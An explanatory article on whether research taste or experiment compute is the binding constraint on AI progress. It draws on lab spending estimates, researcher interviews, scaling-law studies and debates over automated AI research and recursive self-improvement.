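# Research Taste versus Experiment Compute as the Limit on AI Progress

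## What are research taste and experiment compute?

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind improve their models by training on more chips and by looking for methods that get more out of each chip. To find such methods, researchers think of a change and try it on a small model. If the result looks good, they try it again on a larger one, and otherwise they drop it. Testing ideas is unusually expensive in this field because every test means training a model, which occupies specialised chips that rent for around two dollars an hour each, sometimes thousands of them for days.

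Research taste and experiment compute are two inputs to this search. Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results. Experiment compute is the computing power a lab spends on testing ideas, as distinct from training the final model or serving users. Researchers disagree about which of the two holds progress back more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which gives the disagreement practical importance. An AI system with good judgment could speed the field up a great deal if judgment is scarce, but would mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas if chips are scarce.

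### From an idea to the main training run

Labs guard the details of their research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The example that follows is therefore invented and uses round numbers of chips. Its price for an hour on an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, is the real going rate of about $2, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

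A language model learns by predicting text. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its answers. The optimiser is the rule that sets how much each weight changes. Suppose a researcher suspects that a change to the optimiser would let a model reach the same quality in fewer training steps. She first decides, largely on her own, whether the idea is worth a week of her time. This uses no compute, except a little inference compute (computing power used to run a trained model) if she discusses the idea with an AI assistant. Then she or a coding agent does the implementation, which means writing, debugging and running the code for an experiment that has already been chosen.

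For the small test, she trains small models with the old rule and the new one at several settings, in twenty runs that each use 64 chips for a day. That comes to about 31,000 chip-hours, or $61,000, which a team can usually spend from its own allotment. The results look good, but gains in small models often shrink or vanish in large ones, so she asks for a larger test, with 2,000 chips for ten days under each rule. This costs about $1.9 million, and her request now competes with those of other teams. Research leads, or whoever allocates the lab's chips, decide which requests to approve.

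The last step is the main training run, and the people responsible for it decide whether to use the new optimiser. Training compute is the computing power spent on this run. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024, Epoch AI assumes a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. A run in the middle of that range, with 70,000 chips for 120 days, takes about 200 million chip-hours and costs $400 million. Adopting the optimiser adds almost nothing to this cost, because the lab would train the model anyway. But the lab risks losing the run if the optimiser causes problems months into training.

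The larger test costs only half of one per cent as much as the main run. But a lab has many ideas, and most of them fail. If 300 ideas reached the larger test in a year, those tests would cost nearly $580 million, much more than the main run.

Suppose the new optimiser works, and the main run reaches a given capability with four fifths of the chip-hours it needed before. Getting the same capability from less computing power through better methods is algorithmic progress, which many writers call software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires, so the optimiser has raised efficiency by a factor of 1.25. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all such gains to date. With this one gain, the 200 million chip-hours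 equal 250 million effective chip-hours.

By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the training time a lab needs to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. About thirty gains the size of the optimiser's, multiplied together, would produce that drop. Cunningham and colleagues add that a fuller measure would also count what models can do beyond predicting text, and would allow for methods that work better at some scales than at others.

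### Taste and implementation

Research taste has three parts, and the researcher used all of them. First, she chose a problem. She could have spent the month cleaning the training data instead, and good work later would not have made up for a poor choice. Second, she designed an experiment. She had to pick model sizes at which the effect would show, and tune the old optimiser as carefully as the new one, since almost any new method looks good against a poorly tuned baseline. Third, she interpreted the results. Suppose the new rule saved 30% of the compute in the small models but only 20% in the larger ones. She would have to judge whether the gain fades with scale and will be gone in the main run, whether there is a bug, or whether the larger models just needed different settings. Experimental taste means design and interpretation together, the parts of research taste a researcher still needs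 when someone else has chosen the problem.

Implementation is a different skill from research taste, and labs have tended to hire for it separately. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with researchers from frontier companies, divides the work between two common job titles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, rank ideas and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. The report acknowledges that the line is not sharp. It puts "analyzing results", one of six categories from an earlier study of AI researchers, on the engineers' side, although its list for scientists includes interpreting unexpected results. Interpreting results takes taste when they are unexpected and is otherwise routine.

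Two measures depend on distinguishing taste from implementation. The labour speed-up is how many times faster researchers get their work done with AI help. If the optimiser takes thirty days from idea to result, with five spent writing code and twenty-five waiting on chips, an agent that writes code five times faster cuts the total to twenty-six days. The whole project goes only about 1.15 times faster because the wait for chips is unchanged, so a labour speed-up is always larger than its effect on overall progress.

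The compute multiplier measures research taste by how many times less experiment compute one researcher needs than another to reach the same result. If the first researcher used twenty runs to settle the small test and a colleague saw that four would be enough, the colleague would have a compute multiplier of 5 on that test. Some labs use the term for an improvement such as the optimiser itself, but "algorithmic gain" is a clearer name for that.

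### How a lab divides its chips

AI labs use their chips to run experiments, train final models and serve users. The usual starting point for estimating the split is Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Using press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference (serving users) and about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute, which covers both experiments and training. Epoch AI separately estimates that the final training runs of the released models cost only about $500 million. Of the total of about $6.8 billion, roughly 7% therefore went to final runs, 26% to serving users, and the remaining two thirds to everything that comes before a final run.

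That last share is an upper bound on experiment compute, because it also includes generating synthetic training data and training models that OpenAI never released. The $5 billion is uncertain, since the documents projected the last quarter of 2024 and spread research costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked the pattern against MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish accounts when they went public. Epoch AI also made an estimate for Anthropic, using reporting by The Information.

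| Company and period | R&D compute | Final runs as share of R&D compute | Serving users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion | Epoch AI; Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | – | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | – | Denain and Wu |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | – | about $2.7 billion | Epoch AI |

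MiniMax's share is higher in large part because of one video model, Hailuo 02. Without it, the share is closer to 12%. These are shares of spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle between them. Experiments would therefore make up a somewhat smaller share of the computation actually performed.

The size of a final training run is a poor guide to how much a lab experiments. GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

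Serving users has since taken a larger share of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. OpenAI's accounts for that year suggest a larger share for research. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's R&D spending included $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft alone, while its entire cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, though these figures do not isolate spending on chips.

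The totals for 2026 are far larger. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to the same Epoch AI explorer. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, according to its share prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, including infrastructure. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects training to take nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion it plans to spend on training and running models through 2030. That is about two thirds, close to the share that went to R&D in 2024 and 2025 combined.

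Outsiders have a harder time learning how the R&D part is split between experiments and final runs. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to release, among other data, the fraction of R&D spending that goes to each input. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

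### What it means for an input to be the binding constraint

Calling compute or taste "the bottleneck" can mean two things. The weaker claim is that a little more of it would speed up progress more than a little more of anything else. The stronger claim is that progress cannot pass a certain speed without more of it, whatever else a lab adds. The "binding constraint" is the input for which the weaker claim is currently true.

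A hypothetical lab prepares 1,000 ideas a month but has enough chips to test only 400. One idea in twenty works, and nobody can tell which, so the lab picks 400 at random and finds 20 improvements. Compute is the binding constraint because chips for another 40 tests would bring two more improvements, while another 40 ideas of the same quality would bring none.

Better taste could raise the total above 20 on the same chips. Fifty of the 1,000 ideas are good, so a researcher with enough taste to get all fifty into the 400 tests would find 50 improvements. Picking at random, the lab would need 1,000 tests to find them all, so her compute multiplier is 2.5. Compute still limits the total, because confirming each improvement takes at least one test, so 400 tests can confirm at most 400 improvements, however good the ideas. That limit rises if better design makes each test smaller.

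The limiting input can also change. If the lab triples its chips, it can run 1,200 tests but has only 1,000 ideas ready, so the people and agents who prepare ideas become the limit. If better tools then double their output to 2,000 ideas, compute is the limit again. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that labs respond to this shift, since a lab whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute.

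Whether a marginal limit becomes a ceiling depends on how easily one input can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is near 0, a lab needs the inputs in fixed proportion, like drivers and lorries. When it is above 1, either input can largely replace the other. At any value below 1, output eventually approaches a ceiling if one input keeps growing while the other stays fixed. In the imaginary lab, thought can replace many of the 380 failed tests (though researchers learn from failures too), but it cannot replace the confirming ones.

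Real labs have more than two inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, experiment compute, inference compute, data and training compute as possible bottlenecks, and suggest that human labour might be one because of a "lack of taste" in AI agents. Time might be another. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can last three months or more, and a lab cannot shorten the wait just by choosing better experiments. They also consider it unsettled whether experiments must grow along with frontier runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already sometimes extrapolate from very small models, and might get better at it. If experiments must grow, a lab needs more chips every year just to run the same number.

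An advisory model is an AI that reasons and recommends but does not run experiments, act on its own or add computing power. It can therefore help only by changing which experiments the lab runs, how the lab designs them and what people conclude from them. In the imaginary lab, a perfect adviser would raise the number of improvements from 20 a month to 50, or more if it also contributed better ideas, even though compute was the binding constraint from the start. The same adviser would add very little if nobody, however clever, could tell a good idea from a bad one without running it at scale.

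## Why do many researchers say compute is the scarce input?

Theory rarely settles whether a change to a language model will help, so someone has to test it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out the argument sceptics build on this point in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion*. The sceptics accept that a lab can get somewhat more out of its chips by using them carefully, but argue that past a certain point extra researchers, however clever, only lengthen the queue of experiments. Forethought disputes economists' formal version, which is based on the elasticity of substitution, but most of the AI researchers in its earlier interviews accepted the informal one.

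### Nine hundred times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers who worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies had replaced each employee, equal in skill but able to think 30 times as fast, for a total of 900 times the labour. Compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies ran on additional chips. Each researcher picked a past project that had taken at least a month and estimated how fast it would go under these conditions. They then estimated how long the company would need to make several years' or decades' worth of normal progress.

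The table lists an answer such as "three years of progress would take two" as a 1.5× speed-up. The figures for better design and smaller experiments apply only to the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Past project | Overall pace | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of chips and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× over 3 years of normal progress, 3× over 30 | 1.15× | 1.05× | 1.2× |
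| 2 | 2–10× | 3.3× | less than from removing bugs (1.5–2×) | more than from removing bugs | about the same as removing bugs |
| 3 | 8–11×, perhaps far more | 20× | 2–4× | 10× | 10–100× |
| 4 | 10× | 10× over 3 years, about 3× over 10 | 2–5× | "massively" faster | "Doesn't matter very much" |
| 5 | – | 3× over 3 years, 5–10× over 10 | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× | 1.05× |

The researchers estimated that 900 times the labour would give a speed-up of between 1.5 and 20 times. Most of them said the time experiments take to run limited the speed-up. One said their field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Another could list many possible improvements, from the optimiser to the choice of training data, but said a lab would need compute to test each one. A third expected the easy gains to run out and further gains to need more chips. Researcher 4's estimates fit this expectation, falling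 from 10× to about 3× over the longer period, but those of Researchers 1 and 5 rise.

The interviewed researchers disagreed most about research taste. Researchers 1 and 5 thought better experimental design would save 10 to 15%, while Researchers 3 and 4 thought it would make experiments at least twice as fast. One interviewee's gut reaction was that near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another argued that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose experiments, and that past experiments are a poor guide to future ones. On the other side, one researcher suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so someone better at choosing could run more of them. Another considered it a kind of bug to run an experiment and only then realise that the question was misguided, and thought avoiding such mistakes would save a great deal.

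These are guesses by five people from the interviewers' professional networks, made well before AI agents wrote most of the labs' code. The scenario is also more informative about labour than about taste, because each copy has only the judgment of the employee it replaces.

### Methods that behave differently in large models

Labs cannot always replace one large experiment with many small ones, because a method can fail in a small model and work in a large one. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A researcher who tested it only on a small model might have seen no gain and abandoned it. Researchers can also waste a large test on a method whose gains in small models disappear at scale.

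*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how far past gains depended on scale. It started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to train a language model to a given quality fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, the researchers changed one component of a small model at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model tracks word order, and measured how much compute it then needed to reach a fixed quality. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a gain of 21.7× over an LSTM, the usual language model design before the transformer appeared in 2017, but all the changes together gave only 7.9× because improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for the methods they did not test brought the total to about 76×, which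 left a factor of 290 to explain.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by varying the size of the models. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of similar size. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy quality target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

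Another 3.7× came from correcting how labs divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model and text should grow in equal proportion. Together with the previous gain, this correction makes up 88% of the 3,360× that Gundlach and colleagues can account for, measured in logarithms because gains multiply. That share depends partly on published figures. A reader commenting on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong summary of the work, objects that the literature understates the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word.

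Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute would make it harder to discover good methods as well as to benefit from them. The Chinchilla correction supports this better than the transformer does. Even in the smallest runs, a modern transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, so a small test would have shown that the transformer was better and only underestimated by how much. Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's, however, give similar efficiency at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, so comparing them at those sizes would not have shown much difference.

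If the transformer's advantage over older designs widens as models grow, then some of the yearly gain since 2017 comes from rising budgets increasing the benefit of that one discovery. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, another LessWrong post, concludes that a lab with a fixed stock of chips would run fewer experiments and also face much steeper diminishing returns than the historical record suggests.

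The main reply relies on scaling laws, formulas that predict from a series of small runs how a model's errors will fall as compute grows. A researcher trains two methods at four or five sizes each and compares the slopes, which show how fast errors fall. A method that is barely ahead but improves faster will win at scale. Some of the supporting data come from Gundlach and colleagues themselves, who found the transformer's steeper slope in models with fewer than 30 million weights. Their extrapolation covers about a millionfold increase in compute and is within a factor of 6.5 of Ho and colleagues' estimate, although they warn that small errors in the slope would change the result substantially.

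But Kaplan's rule was itself a scaling law. Later work traced the error partly to using models that were too small and not counting all of their weights. A lab that followed the rule would have wasted compute without knowing it. Scaling laws also cannot help with a method that has no visible effect at small sizes, as may be true of human feedback.

### Tests that have to wait for one another

Many chips can run many experiments at once, but a researcher often cannot design the next experiment until the last one has finished. If a project needs four ten-day tests in a row, it takes at least 40 days, however fast an AI does the work in between.

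The lab could save time by running every possible test at the start instead of waiting for each result. If each result could lead to any of three follow-up tests, the lab would finish in ten days but need 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 tests instead of four. A researcher with enough taste to rule out one of the three follow-ups each time would need only 15. Forethought's interviewees also thought that AI copies could watch every run and stop the failures early. Nobody has measured how much time this would save, and the interviewees' estimates for better design, which include early stopping only loosely, range from 10% to 5×.

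These waits also limit how explosive progress could become. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the time for one cycle of the loop, in which better AI helps build better AI, as a separate variable. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if that time falls rapidly towards zero. A lab whose loop includes a training run of several months is far from this. Its progress could still grow faster than exponentially without ever reaching infinity.

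### Full clusters and hungry AI workers

Even short experiments have to wait for chips. Nathan Lambert, who helps train openly published language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *State of play of AI progress* (2025) that the top labs are too short of chips to give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth. He says most research compute goes to fairly well understood improvements for the next model. Sceptics add that labs with this much money would have hired more engineers if they were short of them.

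Labs do compete hard for good engineers, so the hiring argument is weak. The full cluster is better evidence, but it shows only that more chips would help, not that the queued experiments are the right ones.

AI researchers would also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Forethought's scenario gave the copies free compute, but a real lab would have to pay for it. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 researchers with 30,000 AI agents, each writing 70 tokens (word fragments) a second around the clock, at a price of $15 per million tokens. The bill would be about $1 billion a year, before counting what the agents read. That is about a ninth of OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025, which was about $9 billion. The lab would run fewer experiments, but it would accept that if the agents improved the remaining ones by more than an eighth. An AI adviser that a few hundred researchers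 consult occasionally would cost far less.

### Advances found with little compute

The best-documented reply to the sceptics is that many important methods took little compute to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computing operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper. About half of the innovations needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2. Counted separately by hardware, about half needed no more than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 used almost no operations because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, though testing these can still require many chips for a short time.

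The transformer is on Barnett's list, at 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 at its theoretical peak could do that many in about eleven hours, which would cost $22 at current prices. Even if the inventors had tried a thousand variants for every one they reported, the cost would be $22,000 by the same calculation.

Newer methods cost more to develop. Among innovations that needed a noticeable number of operations, the operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year, faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028, or about $560,000 of H100 time at peak speed. At twenty attempts per success, a lab would pay $11 million per innovation, or $1.1 billion for a hundred. Still, the compute behind notable models has grown faster, about 4.1-fold a year by the estimate Gundlach and colleagues use, so the cost of finding a method has been shrinking relative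 to the cost of using it.

Barnett's figures cover only published methods in open models, and they leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that confirmed the methods at scale. Taste reduces the compute used on failed experiments, and the sceptics' argument is mainly about the compute needed for confirmation. The figures may also exceed the minimum required, since researchers with fewer chips might have made the same discoveries with less compute. His results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because a team can discover the transformer on a single machine even if the world then needs enormous clusters to get the full benefit from it.

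### What the sceptics of 2026 argue

Lambert accepts that AI helps with research. In *Where I stand on RSI* (September 2026), he grants that thousands of agents now work fairly productively inside OpenAI and Anthropic. But he doubts that this leads to runaway recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each AI builds a better successor faster than the last one did. According to his *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), that would require models to keep improving themselves, each generation to yield bigger improvements than the one before, and no friction to build up along the way. He expects friction to break all three assumptions and progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve.

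Much of Lambert's case concerns the difference between a better score and a better model. Agents can already run experiments on their own to lower a model's error at predicting text, but people don't always find a model with lower error more useful. Optimising a single score is also a different skill from improving many at once. The best researchers, Lambert writes, make many ideas work together. Gundlach and colleagues' measurements give this some support, since separate gains that should have multiplied to 21.7× came to 7.9× when combined. Lambert also describes his own work on the Tülu 3 models, where a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples unexpectedly improved mathematics as well. He does not think an agent optimising scores would find many gains of that kind.

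This argument is at least as much about judgment as about chips. A reader who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely replied to Lambert's 2025 essay on this point. *AI 2027*, which Lambert was criticising, forecasts that agents that automate only coding would speed up research about fivefold. It predicts a 25-fold speedup only for AI that beats humans at the whole job, including the messy parts. To refute that forecast, Lambert would have to show that AI cannot learn the messy parts, or that doing them well would not help much without more chips.

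Lambert proposed a way to check his view. If a little more research compute produced much faster progress, labs would prioritize research over serving users, so a falling research share of compute would count against an explosion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research share fell between 2024 and 2025. That fits his prediction, though a company with rapidly growing demand might well have made the same choice.

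Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did the research entirely on its own. On the simplest reading, each round of progress now leads to only 10 to 20% as much progress in the next round through better AI researchers. The rounds add up to between 1.11 and 1.25 times the original progress, and the loop dies out. It would continue indefinitely if the figure were 100%.

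Naam argues that ideas get harder to find, so labs need exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace. Better AI may therefore be maintaining the current rate of progress instead of raising it. Google has reported no significant speed-up, which is what he would expect. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also expects AI to design its own successor, provided there is "enough compute". But Naam's estimate depends on data he calls inadequate, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Patel (2026) interprets the evidence differently in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He thinks AI is already speeding up frontier research dramatically and could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

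Other sceptics think people are the limit. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to take over any research task that someone can specify clearly. He thinks humans will then do the essential but hard-to-formalise work between those tasks, and that this work will hold back progress even when AI does everything else.

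## Why do others say taste is the scarce input?

Researchers who stress taste mostly accept that experiments have to wait for chips, but they point out that two teams with the same chips learn different amounts from them. Choosing experiments better therefore does much the same for a lab as buying more hardware. A team whose tests succeed one time in five finds as many improvements with 1,000 chips as one whose tests succeed one time in ten finds with 2,000. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) calls taste a "compute efficiency multiplier" for this reason. It distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to pursue, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to pursue it.

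On this view, a shortage of chips makes taste more valuable. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts how AI might automate its own development. In that forecast, faster coding matters less as a lab runs short of experiment compute, while taste determines how much the lab gains from each experiment it can still run.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI systems' experimental taste, measures the compute multiplier in hours on a single chip, so doubling taste is like having twice the time rather than twice the chips. More time lets a researcher go through more rounds of learning from results, whereas more chips only allow more experiments in each round. Doubling taste in this sense is therefore probably worth more than doubling the cluster.

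### What better selection can save

A hypothetical lab uses 100 units of compute for every improvement it finds. It uses 60 of them to test ideas, and one idea in ten works, so each trial takes six units. It uses the other 40 to confirm at scale the one that works.

If its researchers doubled their hit rate to one in five, they would need five trials per improvement, or 30 units. Each improvement would then take 70 units instead of 100, and the lab would make 1/(0.3 + 0.4) = 1.4 times the progress on the same chips. With perfect selection, which is ten times better than one in ten, the lab would need one six-unit trial per improvement and would make only 1/(0.06 + 0.4) = 2.2 times the progress. Even if researchers could predict the result of every trial without running it, the lab would still have to confirm each winner, which would limit it to 1/0.4 = 2.5 times the progress.

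The ceiling is always one divided by the share of compute used for confirming. The table repeats the calculation for other shares, each with a starting hit rate of one in ten.

| Share spent on confirming | Hit rate doubles | Every trial works | No trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7× | 3.6× | 5× |
| 40% | 1.4× | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| 70% | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.4× |

The gain from better selection also depends on the starting hit rate. If half of all ideas already worked, perfect selection would multiply progress in the 40% case by only 1.4, because the lab would be wasting only half of its trials.

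The confirming share depends heavily on how often large tests fail. In the earlier example of the new optimiser, a small test cost $61,000 and a large one $1.9 million. Suppose the lab runs ten small tests for every large one. If every large test succeeds, confirming takes about 76% of the money, and better selection can make the lab at most 1.3 times as fast. If only one in three succeeds, the two failures count as trials, so the confirming share falls to 25% and the limit rises to about 4 times. At these prices, a researcher who can tell which small gains will survive in a large model saves far more than one who only picks better small tests. Labs do not publish how often their large tests fail, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

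The calculation also treats all improvements as equal. An idea that halves the compute needed for training saves about as much as 34 ideas that each save 2%, and it may take no more compute to confirm. A researcher who finds larger gains can therefore make more progress under the same ceiling, which limits only the number of improvements. The choice of problem matters most here, because tuning an already good method rarely produces gains that large.

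Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, make the related argument that choosing better experiments can speed up research even when AI cannot speed up every task. They are answering a common objection based on Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process nobody can speed up limits the whole. If a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot do it faster, research can go at most ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this assumes researchers keep doing the same tasks. They imagine an AI that is superb at selecting experiments but bad at implementing them. Even if implementation still took half of the researchers' time, the lab could more than double its pace, because it would need fewer experiments for the same progress. They conclude that experiments N times as valuable make progress N times as fast, whatever happens to the rest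 of the process. This holds when each success is worth more, but if only the hit rate improves, the compute spent on confirming results still limits progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's most ambitious claim is that, at the limits of intelligence, better selection alone could be worth a factor of 1,000 or more over the best humans. This would therefore require more than a better hit rate. If the gain per success stayed the same, confirming an improvement would have to take less than a thousandth of the compute the best humans use per success. Otherwise, the AI would have to find much bigger improvements or ways to confirm them with much less compute.

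### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever is the best-known researcher to argue that ideas are scarce. He helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current AI boom, and later co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist. He now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an interview titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

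Sutskever describes 2012 to 2020 as a period when researchers tried many things to see what would happen. From about 2020 to 2025 they mostly scaled up one recipe, pre-training, with more chips and data. Companies liked this because it was a low-risk investment, whereas paying researchers to come up with something new guarantees nothing. But the data will run out, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concludes that the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

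He says research can be limited by a lack of ideas or by the inability to test them. In the 1990s people had good ideas, but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly, so compute was the limit. He thinks compute is now large enough that proving an idea may not take much more of it. His examples are AlexNet, which used two graphics chips, and the original transformer, which used at most 64 chips from 2017 in any one experiment. He guesses those 64 equal about two of today's chips. He also says scaling led everyone to do the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas".

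Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that other researchers built on it because it kept working as compute increased. He asked how SSI, if it has 50 ideas, will know which is the next transformer without the chips that other labs have. In terms of the invented lab, Sutskever's examples show that trials can take little compute, but Patel was asking about the compute needed for confirming.

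Sutskever answered that SSI's research budget is closer to its rivals' than it looks. SSI has raised $3 billion, while larger companies spend much of their money on product staff, many separate lines of work and serving users. Patel replied that OpenAI alone was thought to spend more on experiments each year than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever said that how a company uses its compute is what matters, and that SSI has enough to show whether its ideas are right. He agreed that building the very best system takes much more compute, especially when all the companies work within the same paradigm.

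Sutskever has an interest in this argument, since a small lab can attract investors only if they believe that better ideas can make up for having fewer chips. The larger companies still act as if chips matter, and their compute budgets have kept growing fast. The Decoder reports that Sutskever later clarified that scaling will keep producing improvements but that "something important" will still be missing. That weakens his case about the next model, but not about where the next advance on the scale of the transformer will come from.

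Patel also asked him what research taste is. Sutskever said he looks for beauty, simplicity and the right kind of inspiration from the brain. These give him a belief about how things must be, which sustains him when experiments contradict it. A correct idea can fail because of a bug, and a researcher who always trusts the data would drop it without knowing about the bug. The example of the invented lab leaves out this mistake. A lab that abandons a good idea uses compute on the trial and also loses the improvement, so judgment about failed tests can raise the hit rate as much as judgment about which tests to run. But the same stubbornness would also keep a researcher using compute on a wrong idea, and Sutskever offered no test that separates the two cases in advance.

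### How far apart are median and top researchers?

If taste matters this much, researchers with better taste should make their labs much faster. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed some of their friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked roughly how much faster research would go, with the same computing budget, if everyone at the company were as good as its best person instead of its median one. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's own guess of 4 times. When the question covered only research taste, not engineering skill, the median was 3.25 times.

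No real lab consists entirely of median researchers, so 6.25 overstates what a lab could gain by raising everyone to the top level. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that an actual lab, with its mix of people, is already halfway between an all-median lab and an all-top one. Because speed-ups multiply, halfway means the square root of 6.25, so the actual lab is 2.5 times faster than the all-median lab, and the all-top lab is 2.5 times faster than the actual one. They give a 90% range of 1.25 to 5 for that second step. The same assumption applied to taste alone reduces the speed-up from 3.25 to about 1.8.

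The halfway point is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. The AI Futures Model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and that a lab's taste is the average over its staff. Ability follows a bell curve in the model, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5, and the average is only about 1.1 times the median. Raising everyone to the 99.9th percentile would then multiply the lab's taste by 3.4, almost twice the 1.8 that the halfway assumption gives.

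How much a lab would gain from closing the gap in taste between its median and top researchers depends on who decides how it uses its chips. Averaging taste across researchers suits a lab in which each one controls an equal share of the experiments. But the best people often set the direction for everyone else, so a lab whose research leads choose all the large tests may already have most of the benefit of its best judgment. Such a lab may have little to gain from closing the gap, even if the gap is wide. The forecasters have acknowledged that a plain average is crude.

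The sample was only eight friends of the forecasters, none of whom had seen the labs in the question. Their answers are also hard to reconcile with those of the two Forethought interviewees who expected little from better-designed experiments, although Forethought asked about faster copies of existing staff, not better researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite the very high pay of top researchers. This is some evidence that companies believe the gap exists, but a company may also pay for what someone knows about a rival's methods.

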